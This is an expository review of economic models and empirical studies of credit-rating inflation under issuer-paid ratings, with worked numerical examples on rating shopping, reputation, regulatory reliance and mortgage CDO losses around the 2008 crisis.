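*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) gives the most direct model of an issuer-paid rating. A security is equally likely to be good, meaning it never defaults, or bad, meaning it defaults with probability *p*. The agency examines the security and gets a good or bad signal, which is correct with probability *e* (between one half and one). It then proposes a rating of G or B. The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it, and pays the fee, φ, only if it does. A B rating can only lower the security's price, so no issuer buys one and the agency earns nothing from proposing it.

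The agency also has future profits to protect, and the paper calls these ρ. If a G-rated security defaults, investors find out whether the agency had really seen a good signal. If it had not, they ignore its ratings from then on. Suppose, then, that the agency has seen a bad signal. Reporting B keeps ρ safe and brings in no fee. Reporting G brings in φ but puts ρ at risk: the security is truly bad with probability *e* and then defaults with probability *p*, so the agency loses its future profits with probability *ep*. It inflates the rating when

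φ > *ep*ρ

and reports its signal truthfully when the fee is smaller than that.

Suppose the fee is $750,000, the top of S&P's list prices for a CDO, *e* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.2. The chance of exposure is then 18%. If the agency's future profits are worth $5 million, inflating the rating costs it $900,000 on average, which is more than the fee, so it stays honest. In a boom, bad securities default less often. If *p* drops to 0.1, the expected cost falls to $450,000, and the agency gains by taking the same fee and reporting G.

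The $5 million is an invented figure, and a realistic one would be far larger. S&P took in $265 million from mortgage-backed securities and CDOs in 2006 alone. Against even one year of that revenue, a $750,000 fee would be tempting only if the chance of exposure were below 0.3%. This seems to support the agencies, which always said that no single deal was worth their good name, but a big bank brought many deals, and an agency that quarrelled with it risked losing the fees from all the business it might take elsewhere. Bolton and colleagues therefore conclude that an agency will be more generous to issuers that come back often or sell larger issues.

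The model probably also overstates the risk of exposure. It assumes that a default reveals whether the agency lied, which the paper calls a "somewhat extreme assumption". After 2008, Senate investigators with thousands of internal documents could not separate dishonest ratings from mistaken ones. If a default exposed the lie only one time in twenty, the expected cost of inflating a rating would be a twentieth of *ep*ρ.

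### What trusting buyers are worth

The agency sets its fee, φ, according to how much a G rating is worth to the issuer, which depends on the buyers. In the model, a fraction α of investors are trusting and take ratings at face value. The paper suggests pension fund managers as an example, since their pay may depend little on how their investments turn out, and adds that rules restricting managers to highly rated securities could have the same effect. The other, sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives but cannot see its signal.

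Each investor can buy one unit of the security or two, and demands a higher return on the second. Everyone will buy one unit without a rating. Nobody will buy two unless convinced that the security is good. If the agency gives every security a G, sophisticated investors learn nothing from the rating and refuse to pay a higher price, but the issuer can still sell two units to each trusting investor. Let *V*ᴳ be the most it can charge per unit when buyers believe the G, and *V*⁰ the most it can charge for one unrated unit, which it could sell to everybody. Then the inflated rating is worth 2α*V*ᴳ − *V*⁰ to the issuer. A single agency with no competitors can charge that whole amount, and it inflates when

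2α*V*ᴳ − *V*⁰ > *ep*ρ.

Suppose a unit pays 100 unless it defaults, *p* is 0.4 and *e* is 0.9. A unit with a believable G is worth 96 on average, and an unrated unit is worth 80. If investors want at least 59 in return for buying a first unit and 81 for a second, *V*ᴳ is 96 − 81 = 15 and *V*⁰ is 80 − 59 = 21. If 90% of investors are trusting, the inflated rating is worth 27 − 21 = 6, and the agency inflates if its future profits are below about 17. If all investors are trusting, the rating is worth 9 and that limit rises to 25. At 70%, the rating is worth nothing, so the agency has no reason to inflate it.

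With the same figures, if there is no agency, each investor buys one unit and the total gain from trade is 21. An honest agency raises the gain to about 28, because investors buy the second unit when it is worth having. An inflating agency lowers it to 18, because trusting investors buy second units that are not worth the money and sophisticated investors stay away. In this model, investors and issuers together would do better with no ratings than with inflated ones.

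A boom therefore makes agencies less honest, because fewer securities default and a larger share of buyers don't check the ratings. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, add that the value of an agency's reputation also moves with the economy, because it depends on fee income, expectations about the future and how hard other employers compete for the agency's analysts.

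*Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments* (Goldstein and Huang, 2020) explains how ratings can be inflated even when lenders are fully rational. In its model, a rating affects how lenders respond, which affects what the firm does with its money and therefore how likely it is to repay. The agency can give high ratings to somewhat too many firms without making the ratings worthless, and some weak firms use the credit to gamble on recovery. This feedback is plausible for a company that is still making decisions, but less so for a pool of mortgages, because the loans have already been made when the agency sees them.

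Competition between rating agencies does only limited good in Bolton and colleagues' model. With two agencies, each can charge only for the value that a second good rating adds to the first, so each earns less by inflating ratings but also has less future profit to lose by doing so. If agencies report honestly whether there is one or two, buyers and sellers together do better with one, because an issuer facing two can publish the favourable rating and withhold the other. Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings.

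The paper's main model takes ρ as given. A two-period extension sets ρ equal to the profit the agency would earn later, and a single agency then inflates ratings under the same condition as two agencies do. An agency stays honest only if later profits count for at least 1/(*ep*) times as much as present ones, which is nearly three times in the example above. This is hard to satisfy near the end of a boom, when an agency can see that the flow of new securities is about to shrink.

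### Honest opinions, selectively published

Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, and until shortly before the crisis upgrades were more common than downgrades. Any explanation based on issuer payment therefore has to account for why the problem took decades to appear. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, propose that securities became harder to value. In their model, agencies honestly report estimates that are right on average, but published ratings are too high because issuers shop for ratings and publish only the best one.

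The size of this effect is easy to derive. Let two agencies make estimates X₁ and X₂ of a security's true quality μ. Each estimate is normally distributed around μ with standard deviation σ, and the two errors are independent. The larger of any two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average of the two estimates is right on average, so the whole bias is half the expected gap. The difference X₁ − X₂ has mean zero and standard deviation √2 σ, and the average absolute size of such a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The bias is therefore

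½ × √2 σ × √(2/π) = σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ.

An issuer who asks more agencies does better, though each extra opinion helps less than the one before. The table applies the arithmetic to a tranche that actually needs a loss cushion of 20% of the pool to deserve AAA. The agencies' honest estimates have a standard deviation of one percentage point for a simple security and five points for a complex one. The issuer picks the agency that demands the smallest cushion.

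| Opinions requested | Average bias | Cushion, simple security | Cushion, complex security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 19.4% | 17.2% |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 19.0% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 18.8% | 14.2% |

Complexity also gives the issuer its reason to shop for ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp explain that when assets are simple, the agencies' opinions are so close that the issuer gains little by comparing them. In the table, a second opinion saves the issuer about half a point of cushion on the simple security, which may not be worth the effort, and almost three points on the complex one.

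The derivation assumes that the agencies err independently, and shopping explains less of the mortgage ratings if their errors are correlated. With correlation *r*, the bias from two opinions shrinks to σ√((1 − *r*)/π), which is 0.40σ at a correlation of one half and zero when both agencies always make the same mistake. Moody's and S&P had similarly thin loan records, and both badly underestimated the losses. Choosing the more lenient of two agencies cannot produce an error that both share. Shopping is therefore a poor explanation for a year in which more than nine in ten subprime AAA securities ended as junk, though it is a good one for a cushion that was a few points too thin.

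Buyers of a security with two published ratings could also, in principle, protect themselves. If an issuer asks three agencies for ratings and publishes the best two, the higher one is too high by 0.85σ on average, but the lower one is the middle of the three and is unbiased. An investor who always used the lower published rating would have avoided the bias. An investor who knew how many agencies the issuer had approached could instead have subtracted the expected bias. Shopping therefore misleads only buyers who make no such correction, which is hard to make when the issuer keeps secret how many agencies it approached.

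Requiring disclosure of every opinion would remove the source of the bias. In their 2023 model, Cole and Cooley find that issuer payment is efficient if the issuer cannot hide a rating. In practice, however, a bank can learn much about an agency's likely view in conversation, before there is any rating to disclose. Bolton and colleagues raise this difficulty and suggest that a regulator might have to audit the process.

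### Income from other business

Rating agencies answered the charge of laxity by saying they would never risk their reputations for a fee. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests that argument in a model where a single agency rates securities repeatedly and its reputation depends on its record. In the model, reputation disciplines the agency only when a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products.

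An example with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose an agency earns 100 a year, part of it from complex securities. Only half of these deserve a high rating, and the agency earns fees only on those it rates highly, so rating them all highly would double its income from them. Suppose also that doing so for a year carries a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost the agency ten years of its ordinary income from all lines of business. The expected cost is 5% of 1,000, or 50. An agency that earns 10 a year from complex securities would gain only 10 by inflating its ratings, so it has no reason to, but one that earns 70 would gain 70, so it does. An agency's other income discourages it from inflating ratings because exposure would put that income at risk too. As complex securities make up a larger share of the agency's income, its other income shrinks relative to the gain from inflating.

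According to Bolton and colleagues, the full model also produces cycles in which the agency builds a reputation with accurate ratings, then uses it up by collecting fees for inflated ratings while investors still believe them. A long, clean record is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because it also makes inflating ratings profitable.

The theory alone cannot establish whether Moody's, which earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from structured finance, was past the danger point, because that point depends on the chance of exposure and the value of future business. The argument also assumes that a scandal over mortgage securities would drive away the agency's other customers. Where the law obliges companies and funds to use the recognised agencies, the agency would keep much of its other income after a scandal, so the risk of losing that income would do less to keep it honest.

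Mathis and colleagues advocate a "platform-pays" model, in which the issuer would pay a central platform, such as an exchange, and the platform would choose and pay the agency. The fee would no longer come from a client who could withdraw it, so the agency would not need a large income from elsewhere to stay honest.

### Rules that reward the label

The models discussed so far treat a rating as information that buyers use, well or badly. *Rating agencies in the face of regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) also accounts for regulators' use of ratings, which means the agency sells a legal advantage as well as an assessment.

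A simplified example reproduces their central result. Half of all securities are good. Buyers will pay 10 extra for a security they know to be good, investigation costs the agency 2 per security, and a high rating brings its holder a regulatory advantage worth *b*. Assume the agency can collect all of this value in fees. If it investigates and gives high ratings only to the good half, it earns (10 + *b*)/2 − 2 per security on average. If it skips the investigation and rates everything highly, buyers learn nothing about quality and pay only for the regulatory advantage, so it earns *b*. Investigating is more profitable when *b* is 4, earning 5 rather than 4, but less profitable when *b* is 8, earning 7 rather than 8. Once *b* exceeds 6, the agency stops investigating and the number of highly rated securities doubles.

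In this example, buyers know that the rating is uninformative and still pay for it because the regulator accepts it. Neither reputation for accuracy nor competition restrains the agencies, since a stricter agency would offer nothing its customers wanted. Having investors pay instead of issuers would not help much either, because investors who benefit from the regulatory advantage also prefer a generous agency.

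In Opp and colleagues' full model, rules that favour high ratings always increase the number of highly rated securities, but they can make ratings either more or less informative. Only a large enough regulatory advantage for high ratings makes it more profitable for the agency to help clients get round the rules than to investigate. Opp and colleagues mainly criticise how regulators used ratings, and an earlier version of their paper describes the forces that let issuer payment work tolerably well where no such rules exist.

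The model fits the mortgage boom well but not completely, because demand for AAA ratings came more from private mandates than from law. A mandate can have the same effect as a law if the manager bound by it cares more about compliance than quality. But the fund that wrote the mandate bears the losses and could rewrite it, so its owners have a reason to care whether the rating is informative.

Stricter rules on what investors can buy may even make rating inflation worse. *Credit Ratings and Structured Finance* (Josephson and Shapiro, 2015) models an agency that helps design the securities it rates. Some investors in the model can buy any security, while others can buy only those that meet a minimum quality requirement. Rating inflation rises when that requirement is raised and falls when the loans in the underlying pool are better.

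### Who should pay

*Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2016) compares ratings paid for by the issuer, ratings paid for by investors, and ratings ordered by a benevolent planner. In the model, the rating agency may or may not work hard on a rating, and nobody else can observe which. Because the risk is that the agency will be careless, the comparison covers errors of any kind, not only ratings that are too high.

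They find that errors are larger when the firm orders the rating than when investors do. Among these models, this result is the clearest support for having investors pay. But even when investors pay, errors are larger than the planner would accept, and investors order ratings too often, when neither the firm nor the planner would think the information worth its price.

Getting a rating agency to work carefully can cost more than the careful work itself. Suppose that careful work costs the agency 4 and raises the chance of a correct rating from 50% to 90%. A flat fee gives the agency no reason to take care. A payment of *w* for each rating that proves correct does, if 0.9*w* − 4 is more than 0.5*w*, so *w* must be above 10. The agency then collects at least 9 on average for work that cost it 4. The surplus of at least 5 is only a transfer, but whoever pays it will count it as a cost and so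 tend to buy less care than would be best for everyone.

Paying an agency for accuracy also makes it reluctant to announce that it was wrong. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh find that even the best payment scheme leaves it slow to acknowledge mistakes. S&P's delays in downgrading subprime securities had more obvious causes, including a shortage of staff, but the theory suggests that some delay would have remained under a better contract.

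These disadvantages add to the old one, that investors who haven't paid can infer the rating from the price. The choice of payer may also matter less than critics think. Cole and Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* that reputation keeps ratings sound in equilibrium even when issuers pay. They allow for some distortion, because an issuer can withhold a rating it dislikes, but they trace the trouble to regulators' reliance on ratings. This conflicts with the finding of Mathis and colleagues on reputation. The two models differ on how much an agency expects to lose by inflating ratings, and resolving that difference requires evidence on how investors treat an agency after its ratings fail.

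### Which assumptions carry the results

The models are easier to compare by what each can do without.

| Model | What the result needs | What it does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Bolton and colleagues | A fee that depends on the rating, and a limited expected cost of exposure | A second agency |
| Skreta and Veldkamp | Hidden opinions that differ, and buyers who do not correct for them | Any dishonest agency |
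| Mathis and colleagues | Too little income from other business | Competition for clients |
| Opp and colleagues | A large enough legal advantage for high ratings | Buyers who are deceived |
| Kashyap and Kovrijnykh | Effort that nobody can observe | Any wish to please the issuer |

Contingent fees matter most in the first of these models, where the agency's temptation is the difference between what it earns for a G and what it earns for a B. A break-up fee, which the issuer pays for a rating it rejects, narrows that difference. If an issuer owed $750,000 for a rating it published and $300,000 for one it rejected, the difference would be only $450,000. In the summer of 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three big agencies under which issuers of mortgage securities would pay for the initial analysis in advance. If the issuer pays the whole fee in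 advance, the difference is zero, and in the model even a small risk of exposure then keeps the agency honest.

Bolton and colleagues would combine payment in advance with compulsory disclosure, because an issuer could otherwise still suppress a rating it dislikes. In their model, the two measures together give the best result that the agency's information allows. They acknowledge that, outside the model, an issuer that has paid in advance can still take its next deal to a more agreeable agency. The measures also create a new problem, since an agency that has already been paid has little reason to do the work. If it can choose how carefully to examine a deal, it won't examine it at all, and an issuer that foresees this won't hire it. Bolton and colleagues therefore also call for public oversight of the agencies' methods.

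Concern for reputation deters an agency less when errors take longer to surface. At an interest rate of 10%, a loss seven years away weighs about half as much as the same loss today, so the fee needed to tempt the agency is about half as large. Some errors never surface, because a weak security may survive in a good economy, and an assessor can expect to keep the profits from those. An assessor has much less room to profit from errors about facts that a second party can check within months.

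All these models treat the agency as a single decision-maker weighing present income against future income, but its employees may leave before a rating fails. A manager whose appraisal depends on revenue and market share, as one manager's did at Moody's in 2003, gets most of the benefit of a fee that year and has only a small stake in the firm's future profits.

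## Statistical studies of mortgage-security ratings

Measuring rating inflation requires knowing what rating an agency under no commercial pressure would have given a security. Nobody can observe that rating, so studies of the mortgage boom use substitutes, such as the output of the agency's own model, a competing agency's assumptions, an outsider's forecast of defaults, or the ratings given to less valuable clients. The choice of substitute affects how much inflation a study finds and how much of it could be honest error.

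### What the agency's own model allowed

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the ratings of 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 with the output of the model that a leading agency used to rate them. The model simulated losses on a CDO's pool and calculated the level that losses would exceed only with the tiny probability the agency allowed for a AAA rating. If that level was 30% of the pool, the top 70% of the CDO could be rated AAA.

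By this measure, the agency could have given AAA to 63.4% of the average CDO, but it actually gave AAA to 75.5%, according to Griffin and Tang's 2009 draft. The increase was largest for the CDOs with the smallest AAA share in the model. In the lowest fifth, the model allowed 42.6% and the agency added 26.8 percentage points, while in the highest fifth it added almost nothing. CDOs with very different pools therefore ended up with similar amounts of AAA.

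The agency had always said that its committees could depart from the model for good reasons, such as an experienced manager or outside insurance. Griffin and Tang found that these factors explained almost none of the adjustments. The adjustments also did not improve the ratings. An adjustment ten points larger was associated with roughly 20% to 40% higher odds of a more severe downgrade, depending on which other factors the calculation controlled for.

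They also found that the agency was not applying its published default limits. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA securities met only the limit for AA. New deals then began to meet the AAA limit, while the agency continued to judge older deals by the looser one. Using the looser limit added only about 2.7 percentage points to the AAA share of a deal, much less than the adjustments did. Together, the adjustments and the looser limit left the average AAA tranche with the protection appropriate to a BBB rating.

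The study's weak point is that the model covered only part of the rating process. Agencies also considered a cash-flow analysis under various patterns of defaults, interest rates and recoveries, which could in principle have justified a larger AAA tranche. Among the 408 deals for which Griffin and Tang had cash-flow results, those with more room to spare received smaller adjustments, the opposite of what would be expected if the cash-flow analysis explained the adjustments. Griffin and Tang acknowledge that another legitimate factor, missing from their data, could still explain them.

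The draft's figures for different types of CDO raise a larger difficulty for anyone who wants to blame the mortgage collapse on these adjustments.

| What the CDO held | Share rated AAA | Amount above the model | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | 72.6% | 16.0 points | 30.0% |
| Corporate bonds | 72.8% | 10.4 points | 24.0% |
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | 79.8% | 8.1 points | 78.6% |
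| Other CDOs | 71.5% | 14.7 points | 63.0% |

The agency's upward adjustments to its model's results were smallest for CDOs of mortgage securities, which suffered the most downgrades. Adjustments were twice as large for CDOs of corporate loans, which performed far better. Among CDOs of the same type, larger adjustments were associated with worse downgrades, but adjustment size cannot explain why mortgage CDOs did so much worse than other types. That difference must come mainly from the agency's inputs to the model, including the ratings of the mortgage securities in the pool and the assumed correlation between their defaults.

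Commercial pressure may also have affected the assumptions used to rate CDOs. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the assumptions of two departments at one agency, one that rated new CDOs and one that monitored them afterwards. The rating department had more to gain from a favourable result, and its assumptions were more favourable. The difference did not come from changes in the pools as managers finished buying assets, from long gaps between the two reports, or from the market's collapse in 2007. If the rating department had followed the monitoring department's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the main test. Both departments belonged to the same firm, so a general lack of data is unlikely to explain the gap.

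### Shopping or catering

In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, rating shopping can inflate ratings even when the agencies are honest. Catering, in which an agency loosens its standards to keep a client, can also inflate them. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, looked for evidence to distinguish the two explanations. If agencies keep to their standards, a CDO rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P has met both agencies' standards and should perform better than one that could obtain only a single rating.

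In a sample of 2,790 CDOs, however, those rated by only one of the two agencies had about 63% lower odds of an "event of default" than those rated by both, after allowing for the year, the type of CDO and the yield investors had demanded. An event of default is a breach of conditions written into a CDO's prospectus and does not depend on an agency's opinion. Investors nevertheless accepted a yield about 0.04 percentage points lower on CDOs with both ratings. That was worth some $1.5 million to the issuer of a typical deal, about three times an agency's fee.

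An earlier study, *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009), found instead that tranches with a single rating, particularly from S&P, were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008, which suggests ratings shopping. According to Griffin and colleagues, that study examined the securities held inside mortgage CDOs, whereas theirs examined the CDOs' own tranches and followed them until June 2010. Both findings could be correct. But only 11% of the deals in the later study had a rating from just one of the two big agencies, so its comparison group is small and may be unusual.

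Griffin and colleagues' more informative test used 716 CDOs for which they had both agencies' assumptions. For the same pool, the agencies' estimates of default probability differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of default correlation by 57%. When the researchers ran both sets of assumptions through the same model, the share of a CDO rated AAA differed by an average of six percentage points. Yet in the larger sample, among tranches that both agencies had rated and at least one had rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96% of these tranches by value.

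The agencies reached this agreement by departing from their models, with the stricter agency moving towards the more lenient one. When Moody's model allowed ten points more AAA than S&P's, S&P granted about seven points more AAA beyond its own model than it otherwise would have. When S&P's model allowed ten points more, Moody's went about three and a half points further beyond its own. These responses to a competitor's numbers conflict with the shopping theory's assumption that agencies keep to their own methods.

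Later downgrades count against the possibility that the adjustments were honest responses to a competitor's opinion. Bankers sometimes told one agency what the other was thinking, and a cautious analyst could reasonably have wondered whether the stricter estimate was a mistake. But an S&P adjustment one standard deviation larger than usual was associated with 93% higher odds of a more severe downgrade, and the corresponding figure for Moody's was between 32% and 42%. Where S&P had originally considered a deal's pool riskier than Moody's had, it also later cut ratings more sharply than Moody's did, so it appears to have returned to its first opinion after the sale.

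These results suggest that the adjustments contained no useful information about risk, but they do not show that the analysts knew this at the time. Moody's also did not disclose its model's output, so the study had to reconstruct the model from published documents. And a wish to win business does not explain why S&P tended to adjust its ratings down towards Moody's when Moody's model was stricter. Griffin and colleagues suggest that bankers designed most deals to fit Moody's model. Consistent with this, actual AAA shares differed from Moody's model by 6.5 points on average, compared with 8.4 points for S&P's.

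### Standards during the boom

CDO ratings depended on the ratings of the mortgage securities inside them. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) covers 3,144 deals backed by subprime and Alt-A loans, nearly 90% of such deals issued from 2001 to 2007. Its data link each deal to its individual mortgages, 12.1 million altogether. The paper measures how strict the ratings were by the loss cushion, the share of a deal below its AAA tranches, and tests whether the cushion kept up with the risk of the loans.

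The main danger in such a study is hindsight, since anyone writing in 2010 knew which loans had defaulted. The economists therefore built a simple default model and re-estimated it every six months, using only data available before each group of deals came to market. The model used borrowers' credit scores, the size of loans relative to house values, recent house-price growth and other information the agencies also had.

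Measured against this forecast, standards became stricter from 2001 to the end of 2004 and then loosened until mid-2007, while the number of deals was at its peak. Over this second period the cushion fell, relative to risk, by about 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A deals, compared with average cushions of only about 18% and 7% over the whole seven years. The published cushions barely moved after 2004. Standards fell because the loans became riskier, house-price growth slowed, and the agencies did not ask for the extra protection needed to offset both changes.

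The ratings were still informative, since deals with larger cushions generally contained worse loans. But among deals with the same cushions, those with riskier loans by the economists' forecast did worse, and so did those with many "low-doc" loans, for which borrowers stated their income without proving it. This was already true of deals from 2001 and 2002. The poor performance of low-doc deals fits the theory that ratings inflation is worst where quality is hardest to assess. It also fits a simpler explanation, that agencies believed what borrowers wrote on their applications.

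Ashcraft and colleagues consider several explanations for the loosening after 2004 and do not settle on one:

- The agencies may have been rating "through the cycle", which means discounting temporary changes in the economy. This would account for some of the pattern, but standards fell even after the economists removed the effect of slower house-price growth.
- The agencies may have reacted late to experience. Early defaults were high on deals from 2001 and 2002, which might explain the later strictness, and low on deals from 2003 to 2005, which might explain the laxity that followed.
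- Fees may have become more tempting as the volume of deals grew, as Bolton and colleagues and Mathis and colleagues predict. Their models have more trouble with the years before 2005, when business was also growing and standards became stricter.

If the agencies were a year or two late in learning from defaults, their ratings would show much the same pattern as if they had become more eager for fees. S&P's emails about losing deals make the fee explanation more credible than the statistics alone do. But every rating in the sample was made under the same payment arrangement, so the study has no comparison group without the incentive to win fees.

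### Ratings for valuable clients

If fees affect ratings, clients who bring more business should receive better ones. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) tested this by comparing mortgage securities from large and small issuers. Large issuers received more generous ratings, particularly from 2004 to 2006, and their securities later performed worse. Investors seem to have been partly aware of this. According to a report on the research in HousingWire, a trade publication, the extra yield on tranches from large issuers in the boom years was about 10% higher than on similarly rated tranches from small ones.

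Large issuers may have differed from small ones in other ways, which weakens this comparison. Ashcraft and colleagues point out that He and colleagues could not control for the quality of the underlying mortgages or the structure of each deal. Large issuers may also have been better at exploiting the agencies' models. The agencies gave bankers their CDO software for free, so a bank could try many combinations of assets and tranches before asking for a rating. A bank that designed many deals would learn where the model was too lenient and build its securities around those weaknesses. Its ratings would then be too high even if the agency treated every client alike.

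Efing and Hau (2015) came closer to measuring a client's value to a particular agency, and found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers who brought them more business. The amount of business is a better measure than the issuer's size because a large issuer may be an important client of one agency and hardly use another. The direction of cause is still uncertain. An issuer will take more deals to an agency whose methods happen to favour its securities, so business and ratings would be linked even if the agency gave no one special treatment.

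### The case for honest error

The agencies' best defence is that small, honest mistakes were enough to ruin the top tranches of CDOs. Coval and colleagues showed this with large simulated pools, but a smaller example is easier to follow. Suppose a CDO holds ten BBB mortgage securities of equal value, each of which either pays in full or pays nothing. The top tranche is 60% of the deal, so it loses money only if five or more of the securities fail.

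If each security fails with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance of five or more failures is the sum of the binomial probabilities

C(10, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(10 − *k*), for *k* from 5 to 10,

which comes to about 0.006%. Now suppose instead that there is a one in ten chance of a national fall in house prices. If prices fall, each security fails with probability 23%, and if they don't, with probability 3%. The average is still 5%, and the correlation between any two failures is only about 0.08. But the chance that the top tranche loses money rises to about 0.57%, some 90 times higher.

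| True behaviour of the ten securities | Correlation | Chance of a loss on the top tranche |
|---|---|---|
| Each fails 5% of the time | 0 | 0.006% |
| Each fails 10% of the time | 0 | 0.16% |
| 23% if house prices fall, 3% otherwise | 0.08 | 0.57% |
| 50% if house prices fall, never otherwise | 0.47 | 6.2% |

An analyst who assumed independence would have rated the tranche AAA in every row with a 5% average. Fitch's ten-year default rates for corporate bonds are 0.19% for AAA and 3.74% for BBB. By that standard, the tranche is too risky for AAA in the third row and riskier than BBB in the last.

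The mistake may be almost unavoidable if the analyst's records cover only years without a fall in house prices. In the third row, such records would show a 3% failure rate and no correlation. Those figures give the top tranche about one chance in 185,000 of a loss, when the true chance is about one in 176. Most subprime records came from such years. Luo, Tang and Wang (2009) used simulations to examine this problem in *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing* and concluded that badly specified models and short data histories contributed to the mispricing of CDOs.

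Ashcraft and colleagues' default model also supports honest error as an explanation. No issuer paid for the model, but it still predicted far fewer defaults than occurred among loans from the end of the boom, because it relied on past experience. An agency free of commercial pressure would probably have underestimated the losses too. Honest error also explains why so many ratings failed together. If every agency learned from the same years of low defaults, they would all have erred in the same direction, so the fact that nearly all the ratings were too high is not in itself a sign of bias.

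Some of the evidence does not fit this defence. A shortage of housing data does not explain why the agency in Griffin and Tang's study used its AA default limit for AAA ratings when it knew its own AAA limit. Honest error also does not explain why the rating department's assumptions differed from the monitoring department's, or why adjustments were larger when a competitor was more lenient. The agencies also had reason to know how uncertain their numbers were, since two experienced firms disagreed by more than half about the correlation in the same pool. Even if both firms were sincere, neither could justify the confidence implied by an AAA rating on a security that depended so heavily on that correlation.

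### Downgrades and cash losses

The failure of the ratings looks much larger when measured by downgrades than by investors' losses. Senate investigators found that 93% of subprime AAA securities from 2006 were downgraded to junk. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, measured investors' eventual losses. By 2013, AAA mortgage securities without a government-backed guarantee had lost an average of 2.3% of their value, and the subprime ones had done particularly well. Most of the losses fell on a small share of the securities. Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the misrating of AAA securities was modest and question whether ratings were a major cause of the crisis. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* (2018) drew the same conclusion from their work.

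The two findings are compatible, partly because a rating need not reflect how much investors lose in a default. S&P rates the likelihood of default, so a security that repays 98% of what it owes and one that repays nothing have both defaulted. If 23 out of 100 AAA securities each lose a tenth of their value, the default rate is 23%, but the average loss is 2.3%. That is still a high average loss for AAA. At Fitch's historical default rate, the average loss over ten years would be 0.19% even if every default wiped out the whole investment.

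Loss cushions help explain the good record of subprime AAA securities. They averaged about 18% of a deal, compared with 7% for Alt-A. A subprime pool could lose 15% of its value without any loss to a typical AAA tranche, but the same loss would wipe out the BBB tranches beneath it, which many CDOs had bought. Ospina and Uhlig's figures cover mortgage-backed securities but not the CDOs built from them, which had far greater losses. Cordell, Huang and Williams expected losses of $420 billion on $641 billion of mortgage CDOs, or about 65%.

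In October 2009, an index of AAA subprime securities from late 2006 stood at 34% of face value, and one for securities from late 2005 stood at 80%. A bank that had to sell or report its holdings at such prices took a large loss, however much the mortgages later paid. Low cash losses therefore weaken the claim that the AAA mortgage securities were worthless, but they don't show that the ratings were right, because investors had bought AAA securities to avoid this kind of uncertainty.

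### A defence of issuer-pays

*Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel 2020), a report for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, defends the issuer-pays model with another long-run measure. The report discloses no funder. Mandel combined the figures Moody's and S&P gave the SEC for securities rated in 2006 and counted how many had defaulted by 2016.

| Rating in 2006 | Mortgage securities that defaulted | CDOs that defaulted |
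|---|---|---|
| Prime (the top grade) | 22% | 19% |
| High grade | 46% | 26% |
| Medium grade | 68% | 40% |
| Below investment grade | 82% | 44% |

Securities with higher ratings defaulted less often, and Mandel argues that investors can reasonably expect only this ranking from an agency, since nobody can predict the economy. Ashcraft and colleagues also found that the ratings were informative. But the agencies told investors that a grade meant the same thing for every type of debt, and the 22% default rate in the top grade was more than a hundred times Fitch's historical rate for AAA companies. Investors who used the grade to decide how much capital to hold, or whether to buy at all, needed the default rate it implied to be roughly right, as well as the ranking.

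Mandel also argues that rating bias partly corrects itself, because investors know that a single rating may be the product of shopping and demand a higher yield. Investors did demand higher yields on CDOs with one rating before the crisis, but CDOs with two ratings did worse. Griffin and colleagues found no sign that yields reflected the agencies' adjustments. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) found that prices followed ratings closely even after allowing for detailed information about the loans, although the differences in ratings that this information didn't explain were much less useful for predicting defaults. The higher yields on large issuers' securities are better evidence for Mandel's view, but while buyers seem to have distrusted some ratings, they seem to have overlooked the features that mattered most.

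Mandel says the government's cases against S&P and Moody's did not have enough evidence for a finding of fraud, but both firms settled, so no court ruled on the question.

### How much payment can explain

A rough calculation for mortgage CDOs suggests that the agency's adjustments to its model's results account for only a small part of AAA investors' losses. The average mortgage CDO in Griffin and Tang's sample was 79.8% AAA, which left a cushion of 20.2% to absorb losses first. Without the adjustments, the cushion would have been 28.3%. If a deal lost 65% of its value, as Cordell and colleagues' figures imply for the average, its AAA investors lost (65 − 20.2)/79.8, or 56% of their money. With the larger cushion, they would have lost (65 − 28.3)/71.7, or 51%. Even if the agency made every adjustment to please a client, following the model would have reduced AAA investors' losses by only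 about five percentage points.

Payment could have done more damage than that, because it may also have influenced the model's assumptions and the ratings of the securities in the pool. Its effect could have been larger for the mortgage securities themselves. A subprime cushion 13 points thicker would probably have kept many AAA tranches out of junk, given how small their eventual cash losses were. Fees therefore caused a large part of those downgrades if they caused all of the loosening after 2004, but much less if the agencies were merely slow to learn. Ashcraft and colleagues' method measures changes in standards, so it cannot detect inflation that was present throughout the period.

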